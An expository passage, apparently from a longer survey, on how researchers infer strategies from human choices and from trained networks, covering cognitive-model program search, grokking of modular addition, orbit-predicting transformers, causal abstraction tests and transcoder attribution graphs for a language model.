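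Next they looked at the ten choices where Centaur had the biggest advantage. In all of them, someone had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The strict tie-break rule can't produce such a choice. So the researchers replaced it with a blend, in which a number σ between 0 and 1 sets how much weight the best-expert strategy gets:

weights = σ × (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1 − σ) × (1, 1, 1, 1)

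If σ is 0.8, the weights are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. A product that only the best expert likes scores 1, and a product that only the two least reliable experts like scores 0.7, so the first product wins despite having fewer good ratings. The blend scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur. The researchers used Centaur to identify which choices were predictable, so that they didn't waste effort explaining noise.

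Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two simple strategies, but their equation for this blend is itself a weighted sum, so it doesn't support their further conclusion that people don't use one. The study ruled out only the weights 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the blend's weights fall off more steeply. Someone who blends the two strategies and someone who weights the four experts by 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 would make each choice with the same probability, so the choices don't show which description is right.

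### A strategy as a set of curves

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025), Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar tried to find strategies without writing down candidates first. They trained networks with one to four units on the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. These networks often predicted choices better than classical models did, and about as well as much larger networks.

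A one-unit network carries a single number from one trial to the next. The rule that updates this number has more adjustable parameters than most classical models, but we can plot the whole rule because there is only one number to follow.

A mouse repeatedly chooses between left and right. One side gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities occasionally swap. We measure the mouse's preference for left, x, as the natural logarithm of the odds that it chooses left. At 0 it is indifferent, at 2 it chooses left 88% of the time, and at −2 it chooses right 88% of the time. We plot x on the horizontal axis and the change in x after a trial on the vertical axis, with four curves because the mouse can go left or right and can get a reward or not.

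Now compare two invented mice. The first learns values. After a reward, its preference moves 30% of the way towards +4 or −4, depending on the side, and after a failure it moves 30% of the way towards 0. The second works out which side is currently the good one, and allows a 5% chance of a swap after each trial. When both are indifferent, their preferences change like this:

| What just happened | Value learner | Swap detector |
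|---|---|---|
| Left, reward | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Left, no reward | 0 | −1.2 |
| Right, reward | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Right, no reward | 0 | +1.2 |

The two models look the same on rewarded trials but differ on failures. For the swap detector, a failure on the left is as good a reason to go right as a reward on the right, so those two curves overlap. The value learner's curves for failures pass through the origin. All its curves are straight lines with a slope of −0.3, which corresponds to a constant learning rate of 30%, while the swap detector's curves bend.

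The preference stops changing where a curve crosses the horizontal axis. The value learner's curve for rewards on the left crosses at 4, so a long run of such rewards would raise the mouse's probability of choosing left to about 98% and no higher.

Plotting real networks this way revealed that the learning rate and the tendency to repeat choices both vary with the current preference. A theorist could have put either effect into an equation, but standard models usually leave them out. However, if a mouse's preference is rarely at −4, the network's curve there is mostly a guess. And if one unit predicts as well as twenty, one number is enough to forecast the choices, but the mouse's brain may store more.

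A network with two or more units can represent the same information along different axes. It could store the values of the left and right options, or their sum and difference, and predict the same choices. This is a simple case of the mimicry that Anderson proved possible for mental images. Disentangled networks, which Kevin Miller and colleagues introduced in 2023, address this by limiting the information each internal variable carries. Training adds noise to each variable and penalizes the network for keeping that noise low. This shuts down variables that don't improve predictions enough to offset the penalty, and the remaining ones tend to have separate, simple update rules. Such a network is easier to read, but the penalty reflects our preference for separate variables, and the animal's own variables may not be separate.

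### Letting a language model write the program

A plot doesn't come with a name for the strategy. To get an explicit rule, several groups now have a language model write candidate programs and let people's choices decide between them. Caroline Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, describe a typical loop:

1. Start with a program that does almost nothing, such as choosing every option equally often.
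2. Give a language model a few earlier programs and their scores, and ask it to change one of them so that it scores better.
3. Fit the new program's parameters to the data and calculate its score.
4. Add it to the pool, and go back to step 2.

In 2025, Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues used an earlier version of this loop to model the choices of humans, rats and fruit flies learning from rewards. For each species, the search found programs that predicted choices better than the best models researchers had written.

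If only accuracy counted, programs would grow without limit. One remedy is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of choices, and L is the probability the program gives to the whole sequence of choices. The preferred program is the one with the lowest BIC. With 100 choices, ln n is about 4.6, so another parameter lowers the BIC only if it makes the sequence more than ten times as probable.

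BIC ignores program length, so it gives the same penalty to a five-line program and a fifty-line program if each has three parameters. In Wang and colleagues' search, every program had the same number of parameters, so BIC could not have measured differences in their complexity. The researchers instead used Halstead effort, a measure from software engineering that rises with the number of operations and variables in the code but ignores whether the variables have meaningful names. Their search looks for programs that no other program beats on both accuracy and effort, rather than combining the two into one number. The researchers then pick the simplest of the most accurate programs.

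Wang and colleagues applied the search to rock-paper-scissors. In an existing dataset, 411 people had played 300-round games against 15 computer opponents, each with a pattern that a player could learn and exploit. Four language models then played the same opponents, and the stronger ones won more often than people did. The best simple programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro both keep track of which moves have worked well and predict what the opponent will do. The program for Gemini makes more elaborate predictions, and when it updates the value of its moves, it also takes into account what the moves it didn't make would have won.

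This finding is more useful than a difference in win rates because it suggests why the rates differ. But Wang and colleagues caution that the programs may not match the real causes of the behaviour, since the search picked them for being short and predicting well.

### When several programs fit

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, show how often different programs fit the same behaviour. They studied people's mistakes on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, they had a language model edit a few lines of a correct program to make it give that answer. This worked for about half of the 7,402 wrong answers, with a median of two different programs for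 each.

Suppose the correct rule is to colour a shape with the rarest colour in the grid, which is red, but someone colours it green. They may have decided that the answer is always green, or they may have picked the most common colour, which happened to be green. A program for either rule would produce the same wrong grid, so one answer isn't enough to tell which rule the person used.

LeGris and colleagues look for what the programs have in common, so they don't have to choose between them. On puzzles for which people had written correct programs, the programs for mistakes were on average 19% shorter than the correct ones. The editing method itself tends to shorten programs, but only by 5% when the researchers ran it on correct answers. So people's mistaken rules seem to be simpler than the right ones, whichever program describes a particular person's rule.

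Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, try to reduce the number of candidates instead. Their system, DisCo, runs a search like the one above but adds a Validator and a Cleaner.

The Validator rejects programs that no participant could be following. Some programs use the choice they are supposed to predict, and others use data from later trials, sometimes by accident. In the programming language Python, position −1 in a list means the last item, so a program that looks up the previous trial when it is on the first one gets the final trial. The Validator changes the later data and checks that earlier predictions stay the same. It also rejects programs that give different predictions when run twice on the same input.

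The Cleaner looks for parameters that can't be estimated separately from the data. Suppose a program multiplies every reward by s and then multiplies the resulting values by β to get the strength of a preference. Setting s to 2 and β to 3 gives the same choices as setting s to 3 and β to 2, so reporting that one patient has a high s and another a high β would be pointless. The Cleaner detects that the two estimates are strongly correlated and prompts the language model to remove one or merge them. It also targets parameters that barely differ between people.

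Kwon and colleagues ran DisCo five times each on a planning task, a learning task and a memory task. When the search started from a classical model, its programs had an average BIC (lower is better) of about 221 on planning, 74 on learning and 56 on memory, compared with 255, 76 and 62 for the best classical models. When the search started from an almost empty program, it did worse on planning but better on learning (71) and memory (52). Starting from an accepted theory can therefore help or hinder a search.

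The checks mattered. GeCCo, a rival system from 2025, ended with a valid program in only three of five runs on each task. Some of its final programs used people's responses to predict those same responses, and others gave probabilities that didn't add up to one. Kwon and colleagues also ran DisCo's search on the planning task, starting from the simpler classical model, without the Validator and the Cleaner. The average BIC fell from 221 to 158 when both were removed. The apparent improvement varied wildly between runs, and much of it probably came from programs that broke the rules, so a suspiciously good fit can be a reason to read the code.

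The Cleaner can also make mistakes. Two parameters may be correlated because people who learn quickly also tend to choose decisively, so merging them would hide a real distinction. A parameter that is the same in everyone may describe something important about the human mind. Neither part of DisCo helps choose between two valid programs that have well-behaved parameters and fit the choices equally well.

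Kwon and colleagues look for evidence outside the task. One parameter in the planning programs sets how much a person plans ahead, and it was consistently higher in younger people and in those with higher IQ scores, as earlier research would suggest. The correlations were only about 0.1 to 0.2, so many rival parameters could probably have matched them. Jagadish and colleagues suggest requiring programs to predict brain activity as well. If the brain works like a program that calculates the value of each option, some brain activity should rise and fall with that value. This test would eliminate some programs, but a matching signal can also be a by-product, as with the microprocessor's transistors that seemed tuned to brightness.

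### Forecasting a choice, naming a strategy, finding it in the head

A model like Centaur is the natural first candidate for predicting choices in a new experiment, because nobody has to write an equation for the task. Psychologists could use it to try out designs before they pay participants. Musslick (2025) compares the potential value of a reliable simulator of participants to that of AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. For this purpose, whether the new experiment resembles those Centaur was trained on matters much more than whether Centaur works like a mind. Someone using it to design a test of digit memory would get badly wrong predictions.

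Training on ten million choices may not be necessary. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) report that other language models predicted people's choices in the two-step planning task about as well as Centaur when given only a description of how the task works. If so, Centaur's success on that task is not a sign that it has acquired anything especially human. A simple precaution, suggested by Liu and Ding's test, is to compare any predictive model with one that uses only the person's previous choices.

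Tiny networks and short programs are better for identifying a strategy, provided they predict about as well as a big network. The big network is useful as a benchmark. When the tie-break rule predicted much less accurately than Centaur, the researchers knew they had missed something, and when the blend predicted about as well as Centaur, they had little reason to add more. The trade-off between prediction and understanding that Chirimuuta found in decoders is much milder here, perhaps because many laboratory tasks give people so few choices.

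With any of these models, a good overall fit does not show that a person uses a particular strategy. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, point out that a model can fit well on average and still fail in the few conditions that experimenters designed to separate rival theories. They recommend testing models on those conditions, and comparing versions with and without a component to see whether the behaviour requires it.

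DisCo's learning task is a good candidate for such a test. People chose among three options, and the best one changed every 15 trials. The classical model explains differences between people by giving each person two learning rates, one for good surprises and one for bad. DisCo's program has one learning rate, but the values of unchosen options fade. If an option starts at 0.2 and loses a tenth of its value on each trial it isn't chosen, it is worth 0.12 after 5 trials and only 0.04 after 15, so people should be slower to return to it when it becomes the best one. In the classical model, its value stays at 0.2 until it is chosen again.

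Experimenters could therefore vary how long an option goes unchosen before it becomes the best, and see whether people take longer to come back to it after a longer gap. If they do, the two learning rates can't fully explain people's choices. Experimenters would still need to intervene on the brain, perhaps with a drug that affects memory but not the response to rewards, to show that the values fade and that people aren't, for example, just forming a habit of choosing something else.

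## Small trained networks that do and do not contain the neat solution

Experimenters can read and change every number in a trained network, so they can overwrite one remembered value and leave everything else alone, which they can't do in a person's brain. If they also choose a task with a known neat solution, such as adding on a clock or predicting an orbit, they can check whether training produced that solution or something else that works.

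### Adding on a circle

Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number P, and keeping the remainder. On a clock, P is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do this with P = 113. The network receives the numbers from 0 to 112 as arbitrary symbols, with no information about their order. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed jump in accuracy "grokking".

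A network that had only memorised its training pairs couldn't answer new ones. Nanda and colleagues concluded that this one had learned trigonometry. It turns each number into an angle, as on a clock face, and combines the angles with two standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here w is the angle between one number and the next, which is 30 degrees on an ordinary clock. The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

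cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

For 10 + 3, the angles are 300 and 90 degrees. The cosine and sine of 300 degrees are 0.5 and −0.87, and those of 90 degrees are 0 and 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which correspond to 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, and its neighbours 0 and 2 each get 0.87.

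With 113 numbers on the circle, consecutive numbers are only about 3 degrees apart, so an answer off by one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network avoids this problem by using several circles that space the numbers differently. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times that angle apart. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and an answer off by one would total about −2.

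Sums of these waves explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. A good fit alone wouldn't show that the network depends on the waves, so Nanda and colleagues also tested it with some frequencies removed. It did no better than guessing without the five key frequencies, but slightly better than the original network when only those five were left.

This evidence is strong for the beginning and end of the calculation, but weaker for the middle. The identities require multiplication, but the units in the network's middle layer only add up their inputs and replace negative totals with zero. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the 2023 account doesn't explain how those units produce the waves that the last step needs.

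### The clock and the pizza

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with P = 59 and found two procedures. The procedure described above, which they called the clock, needs multiplication. A transformer's attention can supply this because it uses some of the network's numbers to weight others. They also trained a version with constant attention weights, so that attention couldn't multiply. It still learned to add well, but used the second procedure, which they called the pizza.

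The pizza starts with the same circle but takes the point midway between the two numbers. For 10 + 3, the midpoint is at (0.25, 0.07), which is 0.26 from the circle's centre, at an angle of 15 degrees. For 7 + 6, which also makes 1, the midpoint is 0.97 from the centre in the opposite direction. The midpoints for every pair that makes 1 lie on the line through these two points. Each other answer has its own line through the centre, so the network has to determine which line the midpoint is on. The region closest to each line is a pair of opposite slices, which gives the pizza its name.

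Both ends of a line mean the same answer, so the network can ignore signs. It can therefore use absolute values, which ordinary units easily compute. In the simplest version, a midpoint (x, y) gives

α = |x| − |y|

β = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

and the arrow (α, β) points roughly towards the answer on the clock face. For 10 + 3, α is 0.18 and β is 0.09, so the arrow points at 27 degrees. The nearest number is 1, at 30 degrees. The trained networks use more complicated sums of the same kind.

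The pizza method can't add numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 10 and 4 have the same midpoint as 11 and 5, although the answers are 2 and 4. The network again relies on several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one needn't be opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the procedures apart. In the pizza, the right answer's score should depend on how far apart the two numbers are on the circle. Their measure, distance irrelevance, is the average variation in that score among pairs that are equally far apart, divided by the variation among all pairs. A value near 0 means that distance explains nearly all the variation. A second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares the effect of nudging the first number's position with the effect of nudging the second's. The two effects are the same if only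 the midpoint matters, but if the network multiplies the positions, the effect of nudging one number generally depends on where the other is.

| | Constant attention ("pizza") | Ordinary attention ("clock") |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99% | 33% |
| Accuracy using only three circles | 91% | 100% |

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with every mixture of constant and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the measures switched fairly abruptly from pizza-like to clock-like values, and wider networks switched at a higher share. But many networks fitted neither description. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6 to 12% of the deeper ones. Others used lines or three-dimensional curves, which they left for later study.

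### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), a group centred on McGill University, argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two procedures are not really different. They compare both to the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about finding a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

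A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to provide exact clues. McCracken and colleagues say that networks use approximate clues instead. Each unit responds to a group of answers close together on one circle, and groups from different circles overlap only near the right answer. From this they predicted that the number of circles would grow roughly with the logarithm of P. Networks trained across a wide range of P fitted the prediction well.

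This is a success because it predicts something about networks that nobody had yet trained. But McCracken and colleagues describe their algorithm as a template, which leaves the details open. Because the template covers both the clock and the pizza, we can't use it to predict whether a particular network will do poorly with numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and say that the clock doesn't occur in practice. They start from the finding that the total input to a unit just after attention is approximately

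cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed angles for that unit. If φ and ψ are equal, this becomes

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The two brackets are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, so the units receive only the midpoint. In a clock, every pair with the same sum should instead map to the same point on the edge of the circle.

In hundreds of trained networks, φ and ψ were usually nearly equal, whether attention was constant or not. The researchers also downloaded one of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had classified as a clock. For one of its circles, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the units' inputs, and the points filled a disc, as midpoints would. A third kind of network, which received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, kept the numbers' positions separate.

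The measurements from 2023 separated two groups of networks, so the groups differ in some way, but this doesn't show that either group runs the algorithm it is named after. Much of the first account still holds, including the circles, the handful of frequencies and the waves at the output. The account of the middle has changed. For that part, Nanda and colleagues had an equation for the result but not for how the units produced it.

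*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) concludes that, during the training of simple two-layer networks, each unit settles on a single frequency and its random starting values determine which one. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that this needn't happen when a network has only one such unit, so training doesn't always have this result.

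### A neat solution that looked messy

Networks can also learn modular multiplication, but for some time their solution seemed much less tidy than the one for addition. When researchers broke the activity down into waves, as Nanda and colleagues had done for addition, they found almost every frequency instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they found so many because they had put the numbers in the wrong order.

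We can see why with P = 7. Starting from 1 and repeatedly multiplying by 3 modulo 7, we get 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then 1 again. If we place these numbers in order around a six-hour clock, with 1 at position 0, we can multiply any two of them by adding their positions around the clock. For example, 2 is at position 2 and 6 is at position 3, so their product is the number at position 5, which is 5. This is correct because 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7.

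After the researchers reordered the numbers this way, they could describe the network's activity with a few frequencies and sort its units into clear groups. The network itself hadn't changed. So a network that looks messy may really be messy, like Thompson's circuit, or it may be neat in a notation that nobody has tried. We can't conclude much from a failure to find a readable solution unless we know which notations the researchers tried.

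### Orbits without gravity

A planet's path also has a neat solution. Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer would arrive at this law by learning to predict orbits. This is the orbit study that *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* took as a warning. The researchers trained a network with 109 million adjustable numbers on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

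They then trained it a little further, or fine-tuned it, to predict forces instead of positions. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. Next, they fine-tuned it on thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for the short formula that best matched its predictions. For five different samples of solar systems, the program returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers did the same with a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

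One could object that the network had no way to learn the masses. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, but a light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun, so their positions reveal very little about their masses. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including the true force at two moments from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Only the distance changes within a system, so those two values should have been enough to fix the scale. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the lighter one swings more widely, which reveals the ratio of the masses. The resulting formula, m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

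The study therefore shows that the network learned to predict orbits almost perfectly without learning a usable law of force. This isn't so surprising, because Kepler could predict orbits from the shape of an ellipse before anyone knew about gravity. Training rewarded the network for predicting positions, which it could do without representing forces.

We learn less from the study about what happens inside the network. Vafa and colleagues tested how it extrapolates from a few examples of a new task. They didn't look for forces in its activity, because a probe may find several variables there and can't show which one the network uses. The network could still contain something like a force in a form that brief fine-tuning doesn't reach. We also shouldn't read the strange formulas as rules stored in the network, because the search returns the best short formula it can find, however bad the predictions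 are. The double cosine probably means that no sensible formula fits. Vafa and colleagues sometimes say only that the network extrapolates "as if" it uses different laws for different samples. Elsewhere they say that it has learned piecemeal rules of thumb, and The Transmitter repeats this. The stronger claim goes beyond their tests, which covered only the network's outputs.

In their experiments with the board game Othello, they took a network that had learned to predict moves and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board position. The network often got the board wrong, but its mistaken board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests it had kept the distinctions that mattered for the next move and lost others.

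*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the orbit result to particular design choices. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so before training, neighbouring positions were no more alike to the network than distant ones. The network could also look back over a long stretch of the orbit. According to the paper, transformers given a long history learn the geometry of the whole orbit, as Kepler did, while those given only a short one learn a local rule based on force.

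A simple equation shows why a short history might have this effect. If the time steps are small, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

and the force determines the acceleration. A network that sees only the last few positions can do well with this rule, while one that sees many has enough points to fit an ellipse. So the network with less information ended up closer to the physicist's model. It would be wrong to conclude from the first study that transformers can't learn such laws, but also wrong to expect them to do so just because the data obey one.

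### Swapping a state between two inputs

To find out whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers need a test of its internal steps. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed one for neural networks from 2021, based on an idea called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a correct abstract description of a network if we can match its variables to parts of the network's activity so that changing either has the corresponding effect. The test works like this:

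1. Write down the algorithm and pick an intermediate variable.
2. Choose the part of the network's activity that is supposed to hold that variable.
3. Run the network on two inputs, and copy that part from the second run into the first.
4. Let the first run finish, and check whether its output is what the algorithm gives after the same swap.

The copying step is called an interchange intervention. Researchers repeat it for many pairs of inputs and report how often the output matches the algorithm's prediction.

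Suppose a network adds three numbers on a 12-hour clock, with 0 in place of 12. We think it adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. We run it on 10, 3 and 4, where the first two make 1 and the answer is 5. We also run it on 2, 5 and 9, where the first two make 7 and the answer is 4. Then we copy the activity that we think holds the sum of the first two from the second run into the first. If we are right, the network should now calculate 7 + 4 and answer 11. Other answers would suggest that the activity holds something else:

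| What the copied activity holds | New answer |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 11 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 0 |
| Only the first number | 9 |
| All three numbers | 4 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 5 |

A linear probe could find the sum of the first two numbers in activity that the network doesn't use, like the battery level in the robot that didn't use it. Swapping that activity would leave the answer at 5.

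### When almost any algorithm passes

The second step is the weak point. A network usually spreads a variable over many units, and each unit also helps carry other variables. So researchers look for a map that translates the activity into new coordinates, some of which hold the variable. They swap those coordinates and translate the result back into activity. Anderson's proof about mental images also uses a translation and its reverse, which let one format mimic another, and they cause a similar problem here.

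A network could have one layer that holds the three numbers a, b and c, followed by one that adds all three at once. This network never adds the first two separately. We can choose a map that translates (a, b, c) into (a + b, b, c). Our first input, (10, 3, 4), becomes (13, 3, 4). We replace the 13 with 7 from the second input. To translate back, we subtract the second number from the first and get (4, 3, 4), which the network adds to make 11. The algorithm passes this swap and every other one, although only the map computes a + b.

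The rival algorithm also passes under a different map, from (a, b, c) to (a, b, b + c). The last two numbers of the second input add up to 14, so the third number becomes 14 − 3 = 11, and the network adds 10, 3 and 11 to get 24, which is 0 on the clock. Two different orders of addition therefore pass the test, although the network follows neither.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves the much more general result that, under mild conditions, any algorithm matches any network perfectly if the map between them is unrestricted. One condition is that every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable, so that a flexible enough map can recover any variable from the activity. In experiments, algorithms scored almost perfectly even on untrained networks with random connections. One of the tasks was to identify who receives something in a sentence that mentions two people. The maps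 also worked on inputs that hadn't been used to find them, so testing on new inputs is not enough to expose the problem.

Even small networks can be explained in more than one way. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several sets of connections could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one set could have several interpretations. They also found that several algorithms could pass the causal test, and that one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

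One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a unit is on only when both of its inputs are on. If "on" means true, the unit computes "and". If "off" means true for the inputs and the output, the same unit computes "or", because its output is off whenever at least one input is off. The wiring and behaviour are the same in both cases, so we need to know what the rest of the network does with the signal before we can prefer one reading.

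Researchers have proposed several restrictions on the map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* suggests allowing only linear maps if there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity. Linear maps can't do much computation of their own, but allowing only linear maps doesn't solve the problem in our adding network, since both of its maps use only addition and subtraction. We could rule out both by allowing only swaps of whole units, but then the test would miss variables that a network spreads over many units.

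Allowing only linear maps may also be too strict. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols and store them in a clearly nonlinear way. It also reports that nobody had yet found a nonlinear example in a pretrained large language model. That might be because such models don't store variables nonlinearly, or because researchers mostly look for variables with linear tools.

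Méloux and colleagues also mention requiring an explanation to meet several complementary criteria. The results with random networks suggest one that is easy to apply, which is to run the same search for a map on an untrained network. If the search succeeds equally well there, we learn little from its success on the trained network about what training produced.

Comparing the output scores as well as the final answer could also distinguish a clock from a pizza. For one circle of an adding network, a researcher could copy the activity just after attention from a run on 7 + 6 into a run on 10 + 3. The answer should stay at 1 under either algorithm. In a clock, the two runs have the same activity at that point, so the scores shouldn't change either. In a pizza, the copy moves the midpoint from 0.26 to 0.97 from the centre, so the score for 1 should rise to nearly four times its previous value.

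## Explaining a language model through a readable substitute

Any output of a trained network can be explained completely and correctly by listing every calculation the network performed to produce it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this list the straightforward explanation and point out that it amounts to a formal proof that the input leads to the output.

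Reading through a language model's calculations rarely helps anyone understand it. A model with 70 billion connection strengths, like the one behind Centaur, performs roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions for each word or part of a word. Someone who read one of these per second would finish after about 4,400 years, and would still not know what the model would do with a different word.

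Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that are compact and use the concepts the network has learned. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's. For instance, the robot's short program is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful to the robot with the table.

Nobody can shorten the full list by hand, so researchers train a second network to do it. The result is a surrogate model, which stands in for the original and is easier to read.

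### Swapping units for features

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. Its attention layers move information from one token to another. The layers between them, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), process the information at each token. Most units in an MLP respond to several unrelated things, so they are hard to label. The usual explanation is that the model has more concepts to represent than units.

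A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP. It has far more units than the MLP, called features, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero at any given moment, so each one can specialise. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to study GPT-2 small, an early language model. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic applied a variant to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the findings.

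Each feature calculates a weighted sum of the information reaching its layer. If the sum is above a threshold, it becomes the feature's activity, and otherwise the activity is zero. The feature then multiplies a fixed pattern of numbers by its activity and adds the result to the layer's output. In Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature has a separate pattern for its own layer and for every later one. Training tries to minimise

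error in reproducing the MLPs' outputs + λ × penalty for active features

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. A larger λ leaves fewer active features to read but makes the copy less accurate. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token, and its reconstruction error was about 22%. People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

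If we replace all the MLPs with the transcoder and keep the original attention layers, we get what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. They tested one on a smaller, 18-layer language model, and its top prediction for the next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted incorrectly and those it predicted with very high confidence, which are easier to match.

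### Correcting the surrogate for one prompt

A surrogate whose output differs from the original model's half the time on such a test is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers correct it. They run the original model on one prompt, record each MLP's output, and add the part the transcoder missed to the surrogate as a constant. If one number in an MLP's output is 10 and the transcoder's features supply 8, the correction is 2. They also copy the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed.

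The corrected surrogate gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but it would do so even if the features were nonsense. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to an approximation of a curve near a point. The line 6x − 9 meets the curve x² at x = 3 and is still close at 3.1, where the values are 9.6 and 9.61, but at 10 they are 51 and 100. Similarly, the corrected surrogate may stop matching the original once we change the prompt or the activity inside the model.

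The advantage of fixing the attention patterns is that features now affect one another in a simple way:

effect of feature A on feature B = activity of A × weight from A to B

All the effects on B add up to its total input. An attribution graph shows these effects as links between the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens. The corrections appear as "error nodes", which have links going out but none coming in, because the method can't trace where they came from.

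Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. A program removes the least important parts, typically leaving a tenth of the nodes, which still explain about four-fifths of the behaviour the full graph explained. Hundreds of nodes may remain, and researchers sort them into groups by hand.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in Haiku itself and switched on California features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This resembles the swaps researchers use to test for causal abstraction, and is good evidence that Haiku uses the intermediate step and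 doesn't rely on the shortcut alone.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say the examples they present are the successes. The estimate depends on what the researchers found satisfying, so it doesn't measure how often the graphs are right.

Sometimes a graph leaves out the computation of interest because it happens in the attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph shows that Haiku answers "B" because a feature marks B as the correct option. It doesn't show how Haiku determined that 1945 was correct, because the method takes the attention patterns as given.

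### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

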